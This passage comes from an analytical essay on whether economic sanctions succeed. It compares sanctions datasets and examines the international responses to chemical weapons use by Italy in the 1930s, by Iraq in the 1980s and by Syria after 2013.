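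Neither figure is precise. In her slides for *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, Elliott herself warned that the data are qualitative, the cases differ greatly, and the statistical models omit much of what drives foreign policy.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) later covered many more cases, 1,412 in total, including 567 in which a state only threatened sanctions. The target gave in at least partly in 27% of all cases. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the rate to 41%. These figures treat 388 cases with no known outcome as failures, and excluding them raises the rates to 37.5% and 56%. Nearly half the cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

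The Global Sanctions Data Base now has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported, from an earlier version, that sanctioning states had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35%. The researchers judged whether a state had achieved each goal from statements by governments or bodies such as the UN. This method can count goals that would have been achieved without sanctions, so its success rate is probably higher than Hufbauer's.

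| Source | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 204 observations | Goal at least partly achieved, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 1914–1990 | 115 | Significant concession with no more credible explanation | Under 5% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1945–2005 | 1,412, including threats | Target gives in at least partly | 27% |
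| Morgan and colleagues | 1945–2005 | 1,412, including threats | Target gives in at least partly, or negotiates a settlement | 41% |
| The New York Times, on the Global Sanctions Data Base | From 1950 | Earlier version of the database | Stated goal at least partly achieved | About 50% of goals |

### Threats that never become sanctions

A government that expects sanctions to hurt may give in as soon as another state threatens them. Its case then never appears in a list of imposed sanctions, which mostly covers governments that thought they could withstand the harm.

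Suppose a state threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Fifty of them believe the threat, expect sanctions to cost more than a concession, and give in. The state imposes sanctions on the other 50, and ten of these find the cost higher than they expected and give in too. The imposed sanctions have succeeded in ten cases out of 50, or 20%, but the policy of threatening sanctions and carrying out the threats has succeeded in 60 out of 100.

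Morgan and colleagues collected threats partly to test this idea. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, they found 576 successes, 262 of them before any sanctions were imposed. The success rate was 46% in cases that never went beyond a threat and 37% in cases where sanctions followed. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't large, perhaps because many of the threats were bluffs that the targets ignored. The Global Sanctions Data Base can't be used to test for the effect because it excludes threats (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020, *The global sanctions data base*).

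Even data that include threats of sanctions miss governments that were deterred without being threatened individually, such as one that decides not to buy nerve agent because it expects sanctions. Under American law, any state that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorists faces sanctions. Morgan and colleagues count such standing threats only against states that break the law, because counting every state that obeys would greatly overstate how well threats work. That is reasonable, but a ban relies heavily on standing threats, so the data leave out what may be the main benefit of enforcing it, which is deterring violations.

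Selection can also make sanctions look more effective than they are. A government may never threaten sanctions if it expects the threat to fail or to start a trade war it can't afford. The most powerful potential targets could therefore be missing from the record.

### Friends and adversaries

In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where the two states had been on cordial terms, 33% where relations were neutral and 19% where they were antagonistic. Of the nearly 50 attempts against adversaries, nine succeeded, and seven of those also involved military force or the threat of it.

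Drezner attributed this pattern to how much future conflict each side expects. An adversary expects more disputes with the sanctioning state, so it worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one and give it a reputation for backing down. An ally expects fewer disputes and can treat the demand as a single issue. The sanctioning state has the same expectations, so it tends to impose sanctions more readily on adversaries than on allies, even though sanctions achieve less against adversaries.

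In 1991, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli voters replaced the government the next year, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees. Iraq, by contrast, lost about half of its national output to the UN sanctions that began in 1990, but didn't leave Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out.

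Sanctions against friends probably succeed more often partly because of how states choose their targets. If a government sanctions a friend only when the friend has much more to lose, it will succeed more often for that reason alone. Hufbauer's statistical tests, which control for other factors, only modestly support the idea that good relations help. Still, the pattern suggests that a ban would be harder to enforce against a rival power, which is likely to see any concession as a defeat.

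### Size, trade and the number of sanctioners

Hufbauer and colleagues find that the target's size makes little difference to the success rate of sanctions. But the median sanctioning state or coalition in their data had an economy nearly 105 times as large as its target's. Finding little difference between ratios of 10 and 200 is weak evidence about a target whose economy is as large as the sanctioning state's. They expect sanctions to work less well against very large targets that are also strong, stable, hostile and autocratic.

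Large economies face sanctions too. The United States was the target in 103 of the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected, more than any other state, and China was the fourth most frequent target. Many of these cases were probably trade disputes, though, and changing a tariff or a safety rule is a much smaller concession than giving up a weapon.

The target's trade with the sanctioning states has a weak overall effect on whether sanctions succeed. In the cases Hufbauer counts as successes, the sanctioning states accounted for an average of 33% of the target's trade, compared with 29% in the failures. The gap is wider when the goal was to weaken the target's military (37% against 21%) or to force another major change of policy (34% against 24%). This suggests that dependence on trade with the sanctioning states matters most when the demand is large, but the effect is seldom statistically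 significant.

The size of the economic loss seems to matter more. Leaving out Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national output and unsuccessful ones 1.6%. Pape disputes this too. Using his own list of successes, he found no significant relationship between the target's loss and the outcome, and he pointed out that even Iraq's enormous losses hadn't made it yield. However, he had at most eight successes, counting the undecided cases, and a test on so few would detect only a very strong effect.

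Studies disagree on whether sanctions succeed more often when states impose them together. Morgan and colleagues find that multilateral sanctions succeeded 51% of the time and unilateral ones 31%. Hufbauer and colleagues find that, on average, the sanctioning state had as much international help in failures as in successes. This may be because states seek help mainly when their goals are ambitious, which would make coalitions look less useful than they are. When the goal was to weaken a military or force another major change, successful cases involved more cooperation than failures. But a coalition takes time to assemble, and its members may agree only on weak measures.

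### Evasion and secondary sanctions

A state that stays out of a coalition weakens sanctions more if it also helps the target. Hufbauer and colleagues call a major power that gives such help a "black knight". Targets received this help in 11% of the successes and 23% of the failures. These figures imply that sanctions succeeded in roughly 20% of the cases with outside help and 38% of those without it. When the goal was to stop a military adventure, sanctions never succeeded against a target that had help.

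Bryan Early, a political scientist who studies sanctions busting, distinguishes governments that aid a target for political reasons from countries whose firms trade with it for profit. Most evasion doesn't need a government's political support, and the for-profit trade often goes through the sanctioning state's own partners. Dubai, for example, became a major route for goods to Iran even though the United Arab Emirates is an American partner.

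Companies in the sanctioning state may also want to evade the rules. In Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon's model, a company that obeys loses business to foreign rivals, and its government may be reluctant to punish disobedience because strict enforcement lets those rivals take the market. Companies that sold more to the target have more to lose, so the trade that gives a government leverage also makes its sanctions harder to enforce.

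Formal sanctions can leave a lot of trade in place. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025) uses data up to 2023 to estimate how sanctions affected trade between Russia and the countries that imposed them. The average effect was negative and statistically significant, but relatively small.

Sanctions seem less likely to succeed the longer they last. Hufbauer's successful cases lasted 4.4 years on average and the failures 8.4, while cases in which a "black knight" state helped the target lasted more than 13. This is partly because sanctions usually end when they succeed. But a target also uses the time to find new suppliers and customers, while voters in the sanctioning states lose interest. If buyers need five years to replace a violator's exports, as they may with minerals, the violator also has those five years to adapt.

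Secondary sanctions are meant to stop evasion by penalising third parties that do business with the sanctioned state. In 2007, Hufbauer and colleagues judged that the US Congress's repeated attempts to use them to make allies cooperate against Iran and Libya had been very costly and had never worked. Under a 1996 law, for instance, the United States could penalise foreign firms that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but it waived the penalties for European firms.

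That verdict now looks too sweeping, since the threat of American penalties did drive many European firms out of Iran after 2018. Cutting trade does not necessarily change what the target does, however. The legality of such penalties is also disputed, as *Economic Sanctions in International Law and Practice* (Asada, 2020) notes, so each use may reduce goodwill toward the United States among the states whose help it needs.

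Older data are a poor guide to how well cutting foreign banks off from the dollar works. Hufbauer and colleagues found that financial sanctions alone succeeded in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for trade restrictions alone, but most of the financial cases were cuts in aid. Cutting aid is a very different measure, and a rich country doesn't receive aid that others could withdraw.

### Applying the averages to weapons bans

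None of these datasets has a category for the use of a banned weapon. Morgan and colleagues sort their cases by 15 issues, including the spread of weapons, human rights and military behaviour, and a chemical attack could fall under any of those three. Hufbauer's success rate for modest goals is more than twice his rate for stopping minor military adventures, so the estimated chance of success depends heavily on which category one chooses. According to Pape, the earlier edition of Hufbauer's study treated nuclear non-proliferation as a modest goal. That classification might suit a country thinking about buying a reprocessing plant, but not a government using gas to win a war.

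States also choose these sanctions differently, sometimes committing to them in law before any violation occurs. *Economic Sanctions and Chemical-Biological Weapons*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes a 1991 American law that directs the president to cut off aid, arms sales, credit and some exports to any government that has used such weapons or made substantial preparations to use them. Sanctions may therefore apply even when officials see little chance of success. A low success rate would then partly result from applying the law consistently, which may be worth doing to deter violations.

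Many penalties for chemical weapons use are targeted sanctions, which seem to change behaviour less often than conventional ones. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the American think tank CNAS, puts the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones. CNAS counts restrictions on whole industries as targeted, so the rate for asset freezes and travel bans alone could differ.

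Success is also harder to observe when the target can hide the weapon. Pape wrote in 1997 that Iraq had not given in after more than five years of extreme sanctions. But American inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Sanctions, UN inspections and defeat in the Gulf War could all have contributed to Iraq's decision, and no outsider could confirm the destruction at the time.

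Libya is a more hopeful example. It gave up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction after years of sanctions, and Hufbauer and colleagues regard the promise to lift those sanctions as an important inducement. Libya's oil exports didn't make it immune to this pressure. But its economy was small, and it didn't need the weapons for a war it was fighting. Russia has the only large economy among the few states sanctioned for using chemical weapons.

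## Partial and withheld sanctions: Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s

Italy and Iraq had both joined the Geneva Protocol, but Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Iraq used it in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Italy also came under broad sanctions for invading Ethiopia, as Iraq did for invading Kuwait in 1990. Other governments were far more willing to penalise these invasions than the use of gas.

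### What the League restricted and what it left out

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Eight days later, League of Nations members ruled by fifty votes to one that Italy had broken the League's founding treaty. Albania, Austria and Hungary abstained. TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions* explains that all three either depended on Italy or had governments ideologically close to Italy's.

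By 19 October a committee of members had agreed on five proposals, which the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee* (1935) gives in full. Members would stop selling arms to Italy, lending to its government and companies, and buying Italian goods other than gold and silver. They would also stop exporting transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron and several metals used in steel alloys to Italy. Under the last proposal, they would buy from one another what they used to buy from Italy, and negotiate with any member that had lost a market there. This is a looser version of the compensation that kept the group of eight together in the earlier example.

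The arms list even included mustard gas, although that made little difference because Italy produced its own.

The League's ban on exports to Italy left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, a 1997 paper by the economic historian Ristuccia, quotes the League's explanation that the ban covered war materials that came mainly from its members. This made some sense, since Italy could buy anything else from non-members. But according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, Winston Churchill pointed out that the list would hurt Italy little. It included aluminium, almost the only metal that Italy produced in surplus, and scrap iron and ore, which Italian industry could manage without as long as it could import pig iron and steel billets.

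The League discussed adding the missing goods to the sanctions on 2 November, put off the decision, and dropped the idea in January 1936. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed an oil embargo again on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have needed roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the existing sanctions began on 18 November.

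The slow start was partly deliberate. Ristuccia writes that officials in the 1930s believed gradual pressure would give the target time to reconsider and spare the sanctioning states unnecessary losses. They also expected the war to last more than a year, so they thought they could add tougher measures later. But the delay gave Italy time to build up stocks.

### Who stayed outside, and why Britain and France held back

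The United States, Germany and Japan were outside the League, and some members didn't fully take part. Switzerland, for example, told the committee that it wouldn't support the boycott of Italian goods, according to Papers Past's *The Sanctions*, an October 1935 press report.

Germany mattered most for coal. It sold Italy about 4.7 million tonnes between November 1935 and June 1936. Ristuccia calculates that Italy could have kept its industry running through a coal embargo with these deliveries, the output of its own mines and its railways' stockpile. Households would have had to use less coal for heating.

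The United States mattered most for oil because it produced two-thirds of the world's supply. American law allowed the president to stop arms sales to countries at war but not oil sales, so his officials tried persuasion instead. The Spectator (1935) reported that the interior secretary was asking exporters to limit their shipments. Strang finds that American oil shipments to Italy nevertheless rose fivefold.

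Britain and France had other reasons to avoid an oil embargo. They wanted Italy as an ally against Germany, and earlier in 1935 the three governments had agreed at Stresa to resist Hitler's attempts to overturn the peace settlement. British leaders also feared that Italy would attack their forces if they cut off its oil. Hugh Wilson, the American representative in Geneva, recalled hearing repeatedly that sanctions mustn't drive Italy to desperation.

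However, Strang argues that British voters strongly supported the League and that ministers expected a crushing defeat in the autumn election if they failed to impose sanctions. Ministers therefore needed measures that would satisfy voters without provoking a war. The sanctions of November 1935, unlike an oil embargo, suited this purpose well.

Britain and France held back from banning oil exports to Italy mainly because they didn't want to lose its help against Germany. Fear of losing trade with Italy explains much less. League members had already agreed to give up Italian goods, and an oil ban would have cost most of them little more.

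### The gas and the League's response

Italy began to use mustard gas in late December 1935, after the League's sanctions had come into force, so the sanctions can't have been a response to it. Carnevale (2023) writes in *Proteste inascoltate*, a study of Ethiopia's protests to the League, that the Italian commander, Pietro Badoglio, turned to gas after an Ethiopian counterattack, and that Rodolfo Graziani did the same on the southern front. At first aircraft dropped the liquid in containers, which affected few soldiers and warned the rest to keep away. Emperor Haile Selassie later told the League that the Italians then fitted sprayers to their aircraft, which flew in groups of up to eighteen and spread a fine rain over large areas. According to Swissinfo, Italy used around 300 tonnes of chemical agents in total.

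Ethiopia complained to the League from the end of 1935 and asked for an impartial enquiry. The League responded by forwarding the complaints to the Italian government, as Eden told the House of Commons in April 1936 (Hansard, 1936).

Later that week Eden pressed the matter in Geneva. Papers Past's *No Progress* reported that Britain submitted evidence from doctors who had treated gas wounds. Eden criticised the Red Cross for refusing to share what it knew, and he asked both Italy and Ethiopia to promise not to use gas, although only Italy was using it.

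Carnevale blames the great powers for opposing an enquiry out of self-interest. This seems a little unfair to Britain by April, when Eden was arguing for some action and clashing with the French. But the League added no sanction in response to Italy's use of gas, and Eden had proposed an oil embargo in March as a way to stop the war. On 4 July, members voted to lift all the sanctions.

### Would an oil embargo have worked?

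Many historians have thought that an oil embargo would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia. A 1952 history of the League of Nations argued that the Italians would have had to retreat without oil for their planes, tanks and lorries. Hitler's interpreter recalled Mussolini saying in 1938 that an embargo would have forced him out within a week.

It is hard to believe that an oil embargo would have stopped Italy's war within a week. League experts estimated in February 1936 that Italy had held at least 700,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in December, while its forces in the war zone used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. Even at the higher rate, that was enough for 23 months of fighting. The experts also thought that a universal embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. If the League had started one with its other sanctions on 18 November, it would have reached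 full effect in late February or early March, only weeks before Italy defeated the last large Ethiopian army at the end of March. An embargo could hardly have deprived the Italian army of fuel in time to stop it.

An oil embargo could still have put pressure on Mussolini by damaging Italian industry. The experts concluded that an embargo by League members would be effective if the United States limited its sales to Italy to their pre-1935 level. Otherwise, oil would only become harder to get and more expensive. A ban on transporting oil wouldn't have helped much, since Italy had enough tankers of its own to bring oil from America.

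To estimate the damage an oil embargo would have done, Ristuccia used monthly data for 1930–35 to model how Italy's demand for crude oil varied with wages, prices and industrial output. He then assumed that League members stopped selling crude in November 1935 and that American companies limited their sales to a peacetime level. If those companies had sold as much each month as in their best peacetime month, 11,415 tonnes, Italy would have received 72% of the crude it needed from March to June 1936, and industrial production would have fallen by 28%. The government could have avoided most of that fall by doubling the price of oil relative to wages. If the companies had sold only their peacetime monthly average, about 2,000 tonnes, production would have fallen by 80%.

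These figures are shaky. The model predicts that Italy would have needed no crude oil at all in June 1936, which can't be right. If June is left out, the 11,415 tonnes would have met only 54% of demand, so production would have fallen by 46% instead of 28%. The calculation also covers only crude oil, of which Italy imported about 220,000 tonnes in 1935. In 1937 Italian transport alone used ten times that amount of fuel oil and similar fuels.

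Ristuccia changed his verdict when he took some of those other fuels into account. In his 1997 paper, he had concluded that an oil embargo by the League alone would have failed. In *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), he concluded that it could have succeeded if it included fuel oil and oil residues and the United States merely kept its exports at peacetime levels. Keeping to those levels could have been enough because the United States had supplied little of Italy's oil before the crisis. Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions* puts the US share of Italian petrol imports in 1934 at 6.6%.

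American exports didn't stay at peacetime levels, though, and Congress was unwilling to make companies limit them. Italy's trade minister wrote in his memoirs that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had promised to keep supplying the country if the League imposed an embargo. Ristuccia thinks Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to cooperate if they had really wanted to, but he admits this is only his opinion.

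An oil embargo would probably have seriously damaged Italian industry if Britain and France had fully committed to it in November and the United States had cooperated. It is less clear whether Mussolini would have given up a war he was winning. He might well have moved closer to Germany sooner, as the British and French feared.

### Iraq's gas attacks and the Security Council

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and its forces were using mustard gas by August 1983. In 1984 they also used tabun, in the first confirmed use of a nerve agent in battle.

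Detection and attribution, which often delay enforcement, went fairly well in Iraq's case. The American government announced in March 1984 that Iraq had used mustard gas. UN experts visited the region that month and several more times up to August 1988, examining patients and analysing samples. They confirmed that Iraqi forces were using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranians.

The Security Council knew all this when it adopted its resolutions on the war. The following table compares three of them with Resolution 661, which it adopted after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

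| Resolution | Date | What the Council did | What it imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 582 | February 1986 | Deplored the use of chemical weapons in the war and reminded both Iran and Iraq of the Geneva Protocol | Nothing |
| 612 | May 1988 | Condemned continued use, expected both sides to refrain, and asked all states to control exports of chemicals to both | Nothing |
| 620 | August 1988 | Condemned the use again and encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate future allegations | Nothing, but promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" against any future use |
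| 661 | August 1990 | Responded to the invasion of Kuwait | A ban on nearly all trade and finance with Iraq and occupied Kuwait |

None of the first three resolutions condemned Iraq by name for using gas. Resolution 612 called for controls on exports to both Iran and Iraq, although investigators had confirmed only Iraqi attacks. Resolution 620 came closest to a threat of sanctions, but the Council adopted it six days after the ceasefire, too late to deter gas attacks on Iranian soldiers.

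The Council's president did name Iraq in a non-binding statement of March 1986, made on behalf of the members. Hurd and Rangwala's (2000) chronology, *U.S. Diplomatic and Commercial Relationships with Iraq, 1980*, reports that the United States voted against even this, while Britain, France, Australia and Denmark abstained. A vote would have been unusual, since the Council normally issues these statements by consensus.

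### Trade, credit and military help

Iraq's suppliers kept selling to it throughout the war. The Soviet Union was its main source of weapons, and France sold it aircraft and missiles. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait lent it billions of dollars. According to Hurd and Rangwala, the United States secretly allowed Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Jordan and Egypt to pass American howitzers, helicopters and bombs on to Iraq.

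The American government had taken Iraq off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1982, which made Iraq eligible for dual-use technology. The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984, eight months after publicly accusing it of using gas. Hurd and Rangwala also cite a Washington Post report that the CIA began giving Iraq intelligence in 1984, and that Iraq used it to adjust its mustard gas attacks.

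Private companies helped as well. One study cited by Hurd and Rangwala lists 207 firms from 21 countries that contributed to Iraq's unconventional weapons programmes during and after the war, 86 of them West German.

Governments backed Iraq mainly because they feared that Iran would win. Iran's revolutionary government was hostile to the United States, called for the overthrow of Arab monarchies, and in 1986 captured the Faw peninsula in southern Iraq, close to Kuwait. Iraq's backers saw its army as the only one standing between Iran and the Gulf's oil fields. They valued Iraq much more for protecting other countries' oil than for its own exports.

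American farmers had a direct interest in trade with Iraq. The US government guaranteed loans that Iraq used to buy American wheat, rice and other food, so if Iraq didn't pay, US taxpayers would have to. JTA's *Congress Imposes Sanctions on Iraq Pending Observance of Worldwide Law* reports that by 1990 Iraq was the largest foreign buyer of American rice. History News Network's *He Has Gassed His Own People* recounts that James Baker, secretary of state from 1989, later wrote that isolating Iraq would have shut American businesses, "particularly agricultural interests", out of significant commercial opportunities.

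### The American sanctions bill of 1988

In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq, with chemical weapons and killed several thousand people. In late August, after the ceasefire with Iran, the Iraqi army used gas against Kurdish villages. Iraq denied it, but American officials had intercepted Iraqi military communications about the attacks.

Claiborne Pell, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, responded with the Prevention of Genocide Act. It would have ended American loans, credits and credit guarantees to Iraq, banned exports of sensitive technology, and stopped imports of Iraqi oil. The sanctions could have been lifted once the president certified that Iraq had stopped using gas. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 9 September, 18 hours after it was drafted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genocide Alleged*.

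The Reagan administration opposed it immediately. The State Department called it "premature", and officials argued that sanctions would interfere with talks meant to persuade Iraq to give up chemical weapons. One official complained in the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes for Iraq Sanctions* that such measures "bind our hands". Farm organisations objected to losing subsidised food exports, and oil companies to a boycott of Iraqi oil.

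These lobbies got some of what they wanted. On 27 September the House passed a milder bill by 388 to 16. In October negotiators from the two chambers agreed on an immediate ban only on exports of arms and high-technology equipment. The United States sold Iraq no weapons, but it did sell about $200 million worth of radios, electronics and machinery with possible military uses, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The president would have had to add further sanctions later from a list that included the oil ban. Leaving out an immediate farm embargo removed the main obstacle in the House.

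The Senate attached this compromise to a tax bill by 87 votes to 0, but negotiators removed it from the final version. The Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Over Iraq's Gas Use Die in Congress* attributes this to a power struggle between the chambers. Pell accused two senior House members of blocking the measure to make the Senate accept other foreign policy provisions. One of these would have ended military cooperation with New Zealand because it refused visits by nuclear-armed American warships. Congress then adjourned without enacting the sanctions.

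The administration's opposition to the bill probably did more to protect Iraq than farmers and oil companies did. Those groups weakened the bill, but the weakened version still had overwhelming support, and it failed in a dispute that had little to do with Iraq. The president could have restricted exports to Iraq without waiting for Congress. Instead, officials approved 65 licences for dual-use exports between September and December 1988, a faster rate than in the first eight months of the year.

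Congress was also slow to act. Iraq had been gassing Iranian soldiers for five years before either chamber voted for sanctions, even though this was a war between states and the Geneva Protocol clearly applied. Iraq's attacks on its own civilians finally prompted a vote, but Congress had no general law on sanctions for chemical weapons use until 1991.

### Export controls and the Australia Group

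The most lasting response to Iraq's gas attacks was a change in how governments license chemical exports. The UN's 1984 investigation led to the discovery that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients for its gas through ordinary trade. Several governments began to require licences to export these chemicals, but each had its own list, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their rules, and 15 countries first met in Brussels in June 1985.

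Members of the Australia Group agree on a common list of chemicals and equipment, and each uses its national law to require companies to get a licence before exporting anything on it. Officials check who the buyer is and what the goods are for. If a member refuses a licence because it suspects a weapons programme, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This stops a company in one member country from making a sale that another member has refused. The group decides by consensus and has no treaty, inspectors or penalties.

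Most of these chemicals are hard to control because they have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step. A government that banned its export would hurt textile and ink makers worldwide, while an official who licenses a sale has to trust the buyer's account of its business.

Export controls seem to have made it harder for Iraq to buy the ingredients for poison gas. In the later 1980s it began building plants near Fallujah to make its own, which took money and time. But Iraq might have built them anyway if it wanted large amounts of gas, so it is hard to know how much of the effort was due to the controls.

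The Australia Group's export controls didn't stop Iraq from making chemical weapons. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, supplied Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought mainly in the United States and Japan. He kept delivering until 1988, although the Netherlands, the United States and Japan had all belonged to the group from the beginning. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005. The group also had no common list of manufacturing equipment until the early 1990s, after Iraq had been using imported reactors and vessels for years. In March 1989, almost four years after the group's first meeting, the director of the CIA told Congress that Iraq was the world's largest producer of chemical weapons.

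Still, the group outlasted every other measure of the period and had 43 participants by 2018. One reason is surely that it requires so little of its participants. They lose a few suspicious sales, but they don't have to accuse anyone publicly and can keep buying the violator's oil. For the same reason, the group could never have been a penalty for what Iraq had already done.

### August 1990

On 27 July 1990, both houses of Congress voted to end $1.2 billion in loan guarantees to Iraq. The George H. W. Bush administration opposed the cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress OKs Sanctions Against Iraq* (1990). But the House also voted 208 to 191 to let the agriculture secretary keep the guarantees if ending them would hurt American farmers more than Iraq.

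Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. Four days later, the Security Council adopted Resolution 661 by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It required every state to stop buying Iraqi and Kuwaiti goods, including oil, and to stop nearly all sales and payments to Iraq, with exceptions for medicine and, in humanitarian cases, food. Farmers' sales to Iraq no longer had much influence on US policy.

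This decision was expensive, because Iraq and Kuwait together had supplied roughly 7% of the world's oil, and the price about doubled between July and October. Economic importance does not reliably protect a violator. If it did, Iraq would have been safer in August 1990 than at any time during its war with Iran. In 1983 it produced only about a million barrels a day, some 2% of world output, because the war had closed its Gulf terminals and Syria had shut a pipeline. By the summer of 1990 it was producing about three times as much.

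The stakes had changed most, because Iraq had seized all of Kuwait and its army now stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, the largest oil exporter. Saddam Hussein would have gained great influence over oil prices if he had kept Kuwait and intimidated the Saudis. Here the economic value of what Iraq had taken, and might take next, was a reason to act against it. The invasion also threatened every small state with a stronger neighbour, so even governments with no interest in oil had a reason to support the embargo.

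The embargo was easier to bear because Saudi Arabia and other producers had spare capacity and replaced most of the lost oil within a few months. But this doesn't explain why governments had done nothing about Iraq's gas attacks, because producers had even more spare capacity in the mid-1980s. In 1986 oil was so plentiful that the price fell below $15 a barrel. An embargo on Iraqi oil would have cost less then than in 1990.

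Alliances had changed as well. The war with Iran was over, so governments no longer needed Iraq to win it. Saudi Arabia, which had lent Iraq money, now feared its army. The Soviet Union was cooperating with the United States and voted for the embargo against its old customer. Rich states promised billions of dollars to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, which stood to lose heavily from the crisis, much as the League had planned to share its members' losses in 1935.

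Because all this changed within two years, the comparison can't show how much each change mattered. But it does show that the prospect of losing a lot of oil didn't stop governments from imposing sanctions when they cared about the outcome.

### Economic importance and strategic usefulness

Apart from being economically important, a state can be strategically useful, meaning that others want it to stay strong or on their side. Italy was useful against Germany, and Iraq against Iran. Economic importance and strategic usefulness can both discourage sanctions, but in different ways.

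The earlier inequality weighed the expected benefit of sanctions against lost trade (C) and retaliation (R). Strategic usefulness adds another cost, U, the value of the help that the government would lose:

pB > C + R + U

Suppose the expected benefit, pB, is 4 and the lost trade costs 3, with no retaliation. Sanctions are worth imposing if the violator isn't strategically useful, but not if they would also lose help worth 2. A cheaper measure reduces C, perhaps to almost nothing, but may barely reduce U. An ally that feels betrayed by a public condemnation may withdraw its help even if trade continues as before.

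This gives a rough way to tell the two apart. A government that worries mainly about trade should still be willing to condemn the violator or support an investigation, as long as it doesn't expect economic retaliation, while one that wants the violator's help may refuse even that. If Hurd and Rangwala are right, the United States voted in March 1986 against even a statement, which would not have reduced trade. The intelligence that the CIA gave Iraq went well beyond protecting American exports. The great powers' resistance to an enquiry in Ethiopia looks similar, since sending investigators wouldn't have reduced anyone's trade with Italy.

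Economic and strategic importance can't always be separated. Governments wanted Iraq to hold back Iran partly because of the Gulf's oil. The Australia Group is also an awkward case, because some of Iraq's supporters restricted its supplies while helping it in other ways. They may have accepted export controls because the rules applied to many buyers and didn't embarrass Iraq by naming it.

Strategic usefulness can also disappear faster than economic importance. Importers may need years to replace a supplier, but Iraq lost its remaining supporters in Washington and Moscow within days of invading Kuwait. In 1991, three years after Halabja, a coalition drove Iraq out, and the Security Council then made removing Iraq's chemical weapons a condition for lifting the embargo.

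## Attribution, vetoes and the threat of force in Syria

Unlike Saddam Hussein, Bashar al-Assad kept his protectors for eleven years after his army's deadliest gas attack, although Syria mattered far less to the world economy than Iraq did. In 2010, the year before its civil war began, Syria produced less than 0.5% of the world's oil. The European Union had bought most of Syria's oil exports but stopped in 2011 because of Assad's violence against protesters.

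Other governments therefore had little trade to lose by punishing Syria for using gas, but they also had little trade left to cut off. Russia backed Assad. It sold him weapons, kept a naval base on the Syrian coast and could veto any measure in the UN Security Council. If a state with so little economic weight also escaped punishment, economic importance can't be the only thing that protects states from it.

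### The threat of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. American intelligence estimated that more than 1,400 people died, and other estimates are nearer 1,000. UN inspectors, who had come to Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, soon confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate didn't let them determine who used it, according to The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026).

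President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" the year before, and he now prepared a limited strike. But the British Parliament voted 285 to 272 against military action, and Obama then decided to ask Congress for approval, which it might well have refused. Before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons for destruction, and Assad accepted.

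Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. Two weeks later the Security Council unanimously made the deal binding in Resolution 2118. The resolution committed the Council to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in the country used chemical weapons again. However, any such measure would need a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

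Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Probably no other government has given up so large an arsenal during a war.

### The part Syria kept

Reports of chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, before the declared stockpile had left the country. Masterson explains that Syria didn't have to declare or destroy chlorine because it has civilian uses. Assad could therefore comply fully with the destruction plan and still have a gas to drop from helicopters.

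In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the northern town of Khan Shaykhun, which meant that Syria had either hidden some of its programme or rebuilt it.

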